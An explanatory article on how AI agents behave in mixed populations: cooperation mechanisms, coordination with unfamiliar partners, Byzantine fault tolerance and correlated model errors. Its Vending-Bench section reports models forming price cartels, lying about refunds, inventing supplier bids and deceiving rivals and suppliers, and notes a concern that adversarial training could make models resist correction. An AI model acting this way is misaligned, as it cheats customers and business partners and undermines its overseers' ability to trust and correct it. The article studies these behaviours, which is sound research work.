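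A mediator can achieve the same result. Agents let it choose for them, and it cooperates only if both agents have delegated to it. A tit-for-tat agent, by contrast, has to risk cooperating for one round to find out how its partner behaves. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 0.8 chance of another round, tit-for-tat agents would need to make up 25 percent of the population.

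None of these institutions guarantees cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains a stable outcome under all of them, since an agent gains nothing by being the only one willing to sign. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs someone to carry out the mediator's plan. Some benefits also can't be transferred from one agent to another.

A contract protected cooperators from defection, but an agent could still agree to poor terms. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

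The poor results for reputation matter because agents on an open platform may rarely meet the same partner twice. Tit-for-tat can't work there unless agents can learn about each other's past behaviour. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit.

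Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cautions that the comparison covers only particular versions of each institution. Reputation might work better if agents could first agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde also warns that cooperation between agents can harm others. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high, for example, are not behaving well towards their customers.

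### The cost of hardening agents against exploitation

Developers could instead train agents to do well among dishonest ones. One test is Vending-Bench, from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message each other.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so Anthropic removed it. Opus 4.8 then behaved better in Vending-Bench but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

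According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

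The removed training may not account for the whole difference. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs set it to reason less, possibly because long reasoning made it lose track of earlier events. Andon Labs also still observed price-fixing, though less often, contrary to Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared when the training was removed. In one case, Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its rivals and charged about 34 percent more for its main drinks.

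In principle, an agent can resist exploitation without exploiting others. Tit-for-tat never defects first and loses only one round to a defector. A vending agent could similarly check suppliers, refuse to pay in advance and stop dealing with anyone who cheats it. But training that rewards profit among hostile agents may also reward lies, because lies make money too. Anderson adds that pressure to resist other agents could make a model cling to its current goal and become harder for people to correct.

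Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rivals.

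*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena game that turned into a prisoner's dilemma among sellers. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14 to attract their customers, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5. Sol had deceived its rivals, but its customers paid less than they would have under the agreement.

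In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. The results don't show how much of its profit came from cheating, but a customer choosing an agent by its earnings would have picked GPT-6 Sol.

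### Developers as a second population

A developer that removes profitable but harmful training, or delays a release to make it safer, may lose customers to rivals that don't. One response is to make safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

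The case for letting a company relax its safeguards when rivals lack them resembles the case for tit-for-tat. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous system, one company's restraint may prevent little harm while shifting business to the less careful developer. A company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens also gives rivals less reason to keep theirs. And a promise may be more credible if the company could realistically keep it under competition.

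However, tit-for-tat punishes only the partner that defected, while a developer that relaxes its safeguards exposes the public to more risk and may not hurt the rival. A clause that any single rival can trigger is also easy to trigger. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all five keep them is 59 percent. Once one company relaxes its rules, others with similar clauses may follow. They may also do so by mistake, because outsiders can't easily check a competitor's safeguards.

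A developer could make its clause less fragile by requiring independent evidence that a rival's system is dangerous, and by relaxing only the safeguards that no longer reduce the overall risk. Governments could go further and pass a law penalising any developer that drops a required safeguard. Like the payment in the contract example, a large enough penalty would make compliance the better choice no matter how many rivals complied, provided regulators could detect violations.

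## Agents trained with one kind of partner and placed among others

An honest, cooperative agent can still fail with equally cooperative partners because it learned to cooperate with a different kind of partner. Developers often train agents for team games by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies share all its habits, so it never has to learn to work with partners that act differently.

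### A private code

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, left or right. The sender sees which box it is in but can only flash a red or a blue light. The receiver then opens a box, and the team scores 1 if it finds the prize. Red can mean left and blue right, or the reverse, and either code works perfectly. Self-play settles on one code by chance, and the team then scores 1 every time.

When agents from two separate training runs are paired, half of the pairs happen to share a code and always score 1. The other half always open the wrong box, so the average is 0.5, no better than ignoring the light and guessing. An agent's average score with random partners is q, the share of the population that uses its code, even though every agent is trying to help.

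Suppose the sender can also point at the right box, but loses 0.1 points by doing so. Any partner would understand this, so pointing scores 0.9 with everyone. It beats the light whenever fewer than 90 percent of partners share the code. Self-play gives the agent no reason to prefer pointing, because every partner it meets in training already knows the code.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, an opponent gains by exposing the agent's weaknesses, so the agent learns to fix them. In a cooperative game, a copy of the agent would lower its own score by exposing a weakness, so both copies learn to avoid situations where the weakness matters.

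### Hanabi and Overcooked

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must work with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents must work well together from their first game together. Researchers usually test this with cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play as an inexpensive proxy for testing with human partners.

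Many of these tests use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention that agents can learn in self-play, in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner that hadn't learned this convention would take the hint to be about colour.

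Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent such codes by stopping agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In the box game, it would swap the two colours at random during training, so that only pointing worked. Off-belief learning goes further, and in its basic form produces agents that use no conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares the two methods in three-player Hanabi. Clone Bot, in the last column, is a program that imitates human players.

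| Training method | Score with copies of itself | With agents from other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Which method scores higher depends on how often an agent plays with copies of itself. Other-Play would score higher only if copies made up more than 47 percent of the agent's games and agents from other runs made up the rest. Agents trained with either method did much worse with Clone Bot than with agents from other runs of the same method, so good cross-play scores can overstate how well an agent will do with people.

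In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

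Lauffer and colleagues later found a much larger drop. One agent trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a different partner that was also trying to cook. The agent expected both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise, but the partner went counterclockwise and they blocked each other. The researchers had searched for a partner that would cause trouble, so 4.6 is closer to a worst case than to a typical score with an unfamiliar partner.

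### Testing agents in the majority and the minority

A company that makes self-driving cars may not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce Melting Pot, a set of games for testing agents that learn by trial and error. The agents being tested, called the focal population, can practise each game without limit, but must then play it with a background population they did not encounter in practice.

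In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and may need to adapt to the majority's customs. In universalization mode, there are no background agents, and every player runs the same policy (a learned rule for choosing actions).

These modes give three points on the curve S(p) if "well behaved" means following the focal population's own habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which sixteen players plant and harvest berries. With 4 focal agents, each has 3 of its own kind among the 15 other players, a share of 0.2. With 14 focal agents, the share is 13 in 15, or 0.87. Universalization gives a share of 1.

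If "well behaved" means cooperative, however, the share depends on what the background agents do. In the game Clean Up, seven players eat apples that grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. One visitor test places three focal agents with four altruists that clean a lot, and one resident test places four focal agents with three free riders that never clean. If the focal agents also clean, each has six cleaners among its six partners in the visitor test but only three in the resident test. A focal agent can therefore have more cooperative partners when focal agents are the minority than when they are the majority.

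Boat Race comes closer to measuring S(p) directly. Six players find partners and row across a river, and a player who paddles properly loses points if its partner only flails. In different tests, one focal agent joins five others, and all five, one or none of them paddle properly. This gives p = 1, 0.2 and 0 in the same game with the same number of players. At p = 0.2, a good agent should use the eight races to find the one cooperative partner and stay with it. Agapiou and colleagues' summary averages the tests for each game into one score, so it doesn't show how S(p) varies with p.

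### What Melting Pot found

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in 21 games, using about 85 combinations of game and background population. They trained some agents to maximise their own reward and others, which they called prosocial, to maximise the group's average reward. In a version of the stag hunt, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms scored about as well in training as selfish agents did. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial agents did little better than agents acting at random. They had met only cooperators in training and had not learned to protect themselves from defectors.

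Selfish agents did better on average, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Background agents earned more on average alongside prosocial agents. A developer choosing between the two would therefore have to weigh harm to the agent against harm to those around it.

The later version did not reproduce the stag-hunt result. Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in several games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, though selfish agents still did better overall. They had changed the algorithms, the computing setup and the set of tests, so it is unclear what caused the difference from the earlier result.

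In one cooking test, an agent that acted at random outscored every trained agent. It stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them by following habits they had learned with other partners.

Universalization also revealed a weakness that did not show in ordinary training scores. In a game about running chemical reactions, one population did well in training and with background agents but poorly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Its members had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs. In both training and universalization, every player came from the focal population, so no one could have predicted the difference from that population's share alone.

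More recent work extends these tests to agents that learn from recordings instead of live play. In a May 2026 announcement of a seminar on one such benchmark, NataliaFA of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that the benchmark reveals a "significant 'social robustness gap'" but doesn't say how large the gap is.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

Language models learn many human conventions from text, so they might cope better with strangers than agents trained from scratch. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this with the resident and visitor modes. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for tasks such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small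 and now old Google model, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Tasks that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to them.

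The ranking also depended on the partners. In the first stage, the organisers supplied the background players. The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. The agent that had ranked fourth won, and the agent that had ranked first came last, below the baseline, which had ranked sixteenth.

Some of this reshuffling may be chance. The first-stage ratings of the first- and fourth-place agents were so close that the leader would be expected to win only 53 percent of comparisons between them. In the final, the winner's rating implied that it would beat the first-stage leader 68 percent of the time. Three other ranking methods produced the same top three in the final, though all used the same games.

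Smith and colleagues' contest shows that the type of partner matters. It doesn't show how performance changes with the share of focal agents, because the overall scores combine tests in which those agents were the majority with tests in which they were the minority.

### Partners that act at random

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unpredictable partners in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They placed 625 agents running on Llama 4, a Meta model, on a grid where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. They then replaced some of the agents with ones that chose at random between cooperating and defecting.

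Persistence is how often an agent repeats its own last choice to cooperate or defect. Average persistence was 0.579 with no random agents, rose to 0.650 when they made up 40 percent of the population, and fell to 0.540 at 80 percent. Human players in the original experiment averaged 0.640.

The fall is largely due to averaging. An agent that chooses at random repeats itself half the time, so adding more random agents pulls the average towards 0.5. If the published averages include the random agents, we can calculate how often the language-model agents repeated themselves.

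| Share of random agents | Persistence, all agents | Persistence, language-model agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.633 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.650 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.593 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.540 | 0.70 |

The language-model agents repeated their choices more often as random agents joined, and mostly continued to do so. This could mean that they were giving up on cooperation, because an agent can repeat itself more by cooperating less. With no random agents, they cooperated 29 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates with a constant 29 percent probability repeats its previous choice in 0.29² + 0.71² = 59 percent of rounds, close to the measured figure. At a 15 percent probability, it would do so in about 75 percent of rounds.

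An agent would have earned more by defecting against a neighbour that chose at random. If its neighbour cooperated, an agent earned 7 by cooperating and 10 by defecting, and if its neighbour defected, it earned nothing either way. Against a random neighbour, cooperation therefore earned 3.5 on average and defection earned 5. Cooperating also could not make such a neighbour more cooperative in later rounds.

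The random agents cooperated half the time, more often than the language-model agents did, but gave their neighbours no reason to cooperate. Estimating p by counting cooperative acts would therefore overrate the random agents. An unpredictable agent may do nearly as much damage as a hostile one in a population where good conduct depends on reciprocity.

But the evidence for this is weak. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran most conditions only once. In a similar network where neighbours changed every round, the language-model agents' persistence stayed at about 0.61 when 20 percent of agents were made to act randomly. The agents also saw only the previous round, so they could not have worked out which neighbours were acting randomly.

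### Training for unfamiliar partners

The most direct remedy is to train with a wider range of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with many self-play agents from different runs. It also trains with copies of these partners saved earlier in their training, so it plays with both beginners and experts.

Training partners that differ in methods and skill may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which all the training partners had learned to make onion soup, the most efficient choice. When a human tried to make tomato soup instead, the agent spoiled the plan. Training partners therefore need to differ in their goals too.

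Another remedy is for the agent to work out what its partner is doing. Suppose the two agents in the box game play ten rounds and see the result each time. If only the receiver adapts, it can learn the sender's code from the first round and score 9.5 out of 10 on average. But if both switch codes after every failure, they will keep failing, so agents that adapt also need a way to decide which one should change.

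An agent can also learn about its likely partners in advance. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports on a contest in which 21 people played two games of Hanabi with each of seven agents. An agent trained on models of human decisions averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than the previous best. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents built on human play did better with unfamiliar people than human experts did. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours, but many advanced players play mostly with people they know, so humans may learn private conventions too.

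*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a way to check whether an agent has learned to model its partner. The researchers infer the partner's expected move from the agent's prediction of the kitchen's next state, then compare it with the partner's actual move. An agent can predict its partner's move accurately and still respond badly, so this check can't replace a test of how well the pair works together.

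A third approach is to search for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, a partner rewarded only for lowering the team's score learns to sabotage the game. If the receiver in the box game could refuse to open either box, it would always refuse, and the sender would learn nothing useful. Lauffer and colleagues prevent this by requiring every adversarial partner to be rational, meaning that its behaviour must be the best response to at least one possible teammate. This rule excludes refusing, which is never the best response. It still allows a receiver with the opposite code, which shows the sender that not every partner uses its code.

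To find such partners, the researchers train each adversary with a partner called a manipulator. The adversary stays rational because it only tries to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator acts so that the adversary learns habits that will cause trouble for the agent under test. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

They also used this method to train pairs of agents to be as different as possible and compared the results with those of two earlier methods in a small Overcooked kitchen.

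| Method | Score with itself | Score with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational partners | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained with the earlier methods blocked the plate dispenser whenever they met a different partner, which made it look as if they had found incompatible ways of cooking. The rational version worked well with almost any partner in this kitchen. In more complicated kitchens it was less reliable but still did much better with unfamiliar partners than ordinary self-play.

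The agent trained this way was not robust in every test. In a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other, it scored 0.98 in training but 0.25 against one type of rational adversary. An agent trained with another of Lauffer and colleagues' methods scored 0.84 against the same type. Every agent scored zero with a partner that refused to collect coins. Training with rational adversaries can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners with different habits, but it doesn't protect against partners that are willing to harm themselves to do damage.

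### How to test an agent at several shares

A test of S(p) should change only the share of well-behaved agents. The researcher keeps the task, instructions, model versions and population size fixed, and replaces well-behaved agents with badly behaved ones. With ten others around the focal agent, tests at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 well-behaved agents would show roughly how safety varies with the share. The researcher can then run more tests at shares where safety changes quickly, or where a forecast from normal operation places a tipping point. Repeating a test at the same share with twice as many agents would show whether the number of badly behaved agents matters separately from their share.

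The researcher also has to specify what the bad agents do, because a liar, a free rider and an agent that acts at random can produce different curves. Well-behaved partners should come from several sources. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs agents trained with different implementations of the same method, using eight training runs for each. Partners from another developer would be a harder test. Recording the background agents' results as well as the focal agent's would reveal harm to others and help estimate invasion thresholds.

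Where the bad agents are placed matters whenever agents see only part of the population. At each overall share of well-behaved agents, the researcher could place the bad agents at random, then next to the focal agent, then where they have the most connections. Recording what share of the agents the focal agent meets are bad in each case would show whether that share explains any apparent effect of position.

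The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If 95 percent of runs are free of harm at one share of well-behaved agents and 85 percent at another, it takes about 140 independent runs at each share to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 95 to 75 percent takes about 50 at each. For rare harms, 300 runs without an incident show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommends running at least 1,000 trials with each unfamiliar team and resetting the agent's memory after each trial.

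Agents in the same run influence one another, so they aren't independent evidence. Twelve agents in one run whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as four independent agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated most of their error ranges by resampling agents from a single run, which captures differences between agents but not between runs.

Finally, a removal test checks for hysteresis. The researcher starts with only well-behaved agents, replaces them step by step with bad ones, and then reverses the process, waiting at each share until behaviour settles. If safety at p = 0.6 is lower on the way back up than on the way down, it may depend on the population's history as well as its current makeup. A control population run for just as long without bad agents would show whether behaviour was drifting anyway.

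In one of the Clean Up tests, five background agents each clean the river only when at least three other players are cleaning. If all five are already cleaning, each sees four others doing so and continues, but if nobody is cleaning, none of them starts. Whether these agents clean the river can therefore depend on the starting state, and a test that always started from the same state would find only one of these outcomes.

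With language-model agents, the researcher should run the removal test twice, once with the remaining agents' memories and shared files intact and once with them cleared. If safety recovers only after clearing, an operator who replaces bad agents in deployment would also have to clean up what those agents left behind.

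## Tolerating a fixed number of faulty agents, and the problem of identical ones

Engineers often design critical computer systems to keep working with up to a set number of faulty parts. Applied to a population of agents, this approach keeps S(p) flat as long as the share of well-behaved agents, p, stays above a stated level. The guarantee holds whatever the faulty agents do, but it assumes that the other agents work correctly, and agents that share a design may all fail at once.

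### Three generals and four

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described the task as a military one. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can then exchange messages. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. A fault is now called Byzantine if the faulty part may do anything, including sending different messages to different parts.

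Three generals can't reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why with two cases. In the first, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. In the second, the commander is the traitor and orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 reports this truthfully. Lieutenant 1 has to attack in the first case, because the commander is loyal, and he receives the same messages in the second case, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey his order to retreat in the second case, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

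Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered him to do, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. Suppose the commander is a traitor who tells two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat. Every lieutenant hears "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so all three attack. If instead one lieutenant is the traitor and the commander orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so he attacks whatever the traitor tells him.

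In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if n is at least 3f + 1. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating f generals, which is impossible. Four agents can tolerate one faulty member, ten can tolerate three and a hundred can tolerate 33, so p must be above two thirds. Otherwise, the faulty agents can defeat any method, though they may not find the behaviour that does so.

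The limit disappears if agents can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because lieutenant 2 could not then invent an order to retreat. The limit also depends on every agent being able to message every other directly. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), a sparser network must also stay connected after any 2f agents are removed.

### Agreement among language-model agents

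The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that agents will follow one without being given it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was acceptable, so they had no reason to disagree. The agents ran on two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

With no faulty members, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 percent with the larger model and 15.8 percent with the smaller one. The overall rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen. Mentioning that saboteurs might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

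Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents, which made agreement rarer still. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a suitable procedure could have tolerated up to three saboteurs. In most failures the agents ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. Failing to decide in time may be harmless when agents are scheduling a meeting, but not when they are deciding whether to shut down a failing machine.

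Part of the difficulty came from the stopping rule, which required two thirds of all agents to vote to stop. In a group of twelve, if the four saboteurs refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant honest agent could block the decision.

Ordinary code around the agents can supply the missing procedure. Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Before each agent saw the others' proposals, a filter removed the f highest and f lowest proposals. With f = 1, for example, the proposals 20, 22, 23, 25 and 49 become 22, 23 and 25. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed when f was 6, with ten trials per figure.

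| Saboteurs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when there were no saboteurs, so it also compensated for the honest agents' inconsistency. The test was easy, though, because the saboteurs proposed extreme values and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose values within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

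Agents usually need the answer they agree on to be correct. In the design proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some agents score the answers of others, and the system combines the scores with a kind of median, which a minority of false scores can't move far. This works as long as most of the scoring agents are honest, which is a weaker requirement than two thirds. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent judges the replies it receives and filters out the ones it trusts least. Both methods still depend on the honest agents judging well and not all misjudging the same answer.

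### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three agents check whether a claim is true, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

Suppose the agents are either all right or all wrong on 40 percent of claims, and their errors are independent on the rest. Each agent is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the correlation between any two agents' errors is now 0.4.

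| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.1% |

Nine agents are about a hundred times as reliable as one if their errors are independent, but less than three times as reliable if their errors are correlated. In the correlated case, no number of agents can bring the error rate below 4 percent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also derives a minimum error rate of this kind.

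The limit depends on how the errors overlap. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model in which the agents' chance of being right varies from question to question. With the error rate and correlation in the table, that model gives an error rate of about 8 percent for three agents and a limit of about 6 percent. In the study, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted share prices. The correlation was 0.96, so three models from three companies were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected from independent voters.

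A correlation of 0.4 is close to what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

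Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and chose a third of the items from those people disagreed about most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also share errors on questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

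For 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect way of choosing among their answers would have beaten every individual model. Choosing can't help when every model is wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it compared failed on some open-ended maths and coding problems. The correlation between pairs of models understated how often every model failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A safety case for a large panel should therefore measure how often the whole panel fails rather than extrapolate from pairs.

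### Whether different models help

Models from different companies make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests the problem won't disappear as models improve.

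Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the most worrying case, in which two checkers both accept a false claim. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Simple classifiers read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

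The gain is small under the formula. If each checker accepts 10 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0 percent. The more accurate pair would do worse than the less correlated pair only if its correlation exceeded about 0.65. A developer choosing between a more accurate checker and one from another company should therefore usually prefer the more accurate one, unless it is nearly a copy of the model it checks.

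Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The researcher asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Too many faults to tolerate

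Shared errors undermine Byzantine fault tolerance because it tolerates only a fixed number of faulty agents, regardless of why they are faulty. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of several AI validators reviewing a request to change a computer system. Each one follows the voting procedure, signs its own vote and answers on time, but they all overlook the same security boundary and approve a dangerous change.

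With ten validators, f is 3 and an approval would typically need seven signatures, so three saboteurs can't approve a change alone. But the change will pass if four other validators make the same honest mistake and sign it too. If all ten are copies of one model, they could all make that mistake and approve the change without any saboteurs. He and Yu propose keeping a separate limit for shared mistakes, based on how many validators have wrongly approved the same thing in tests.

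A simpler precaution would be to apply the 3f + 1 rule to models as well as to agents. If no model runs more than three of the ten validators, the system can survive the complete failure of any one model, provided all the others work. This requires at least four models. But the measured correlations mean that even four models may share a mistake, as separately written programs did in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that He and Yu cite.

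### Similar agents and a shared resource

Correlation limits the benefit of adding agents to a vote, but when agents share a resource with limited capacity, adding similar agents can make each of them less safe. Suppose N agents each need the resource half the time, and the system can serve 60 percent of them at once. If the agents act independently, the variance of their total demand is N/4. If every pair of agents' decisions has a correlation of ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

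| Agents | Capacity | Overload if independent | Overload if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17% | About 26% |
| 100 | 60 | 2% | About 26% |

A group of independent agents becomes safer as it grows because the agents' demands average out. If their demands are even slightly correlated, the group gets almost none of this benefit, so an operator who planned capacity for independent agents would find the larger system overloaded about thirteen times as often as expected.

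Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, looked for this effect in language models. In their main comparison, four agents shared a resource that could serve two. Each round, every agent decided whether to request it, without communicating with the others. Large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and small ones in 53.8 percent. Agents that decided by tossing a coin would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds, the chance that at least three of four coins come up heads.

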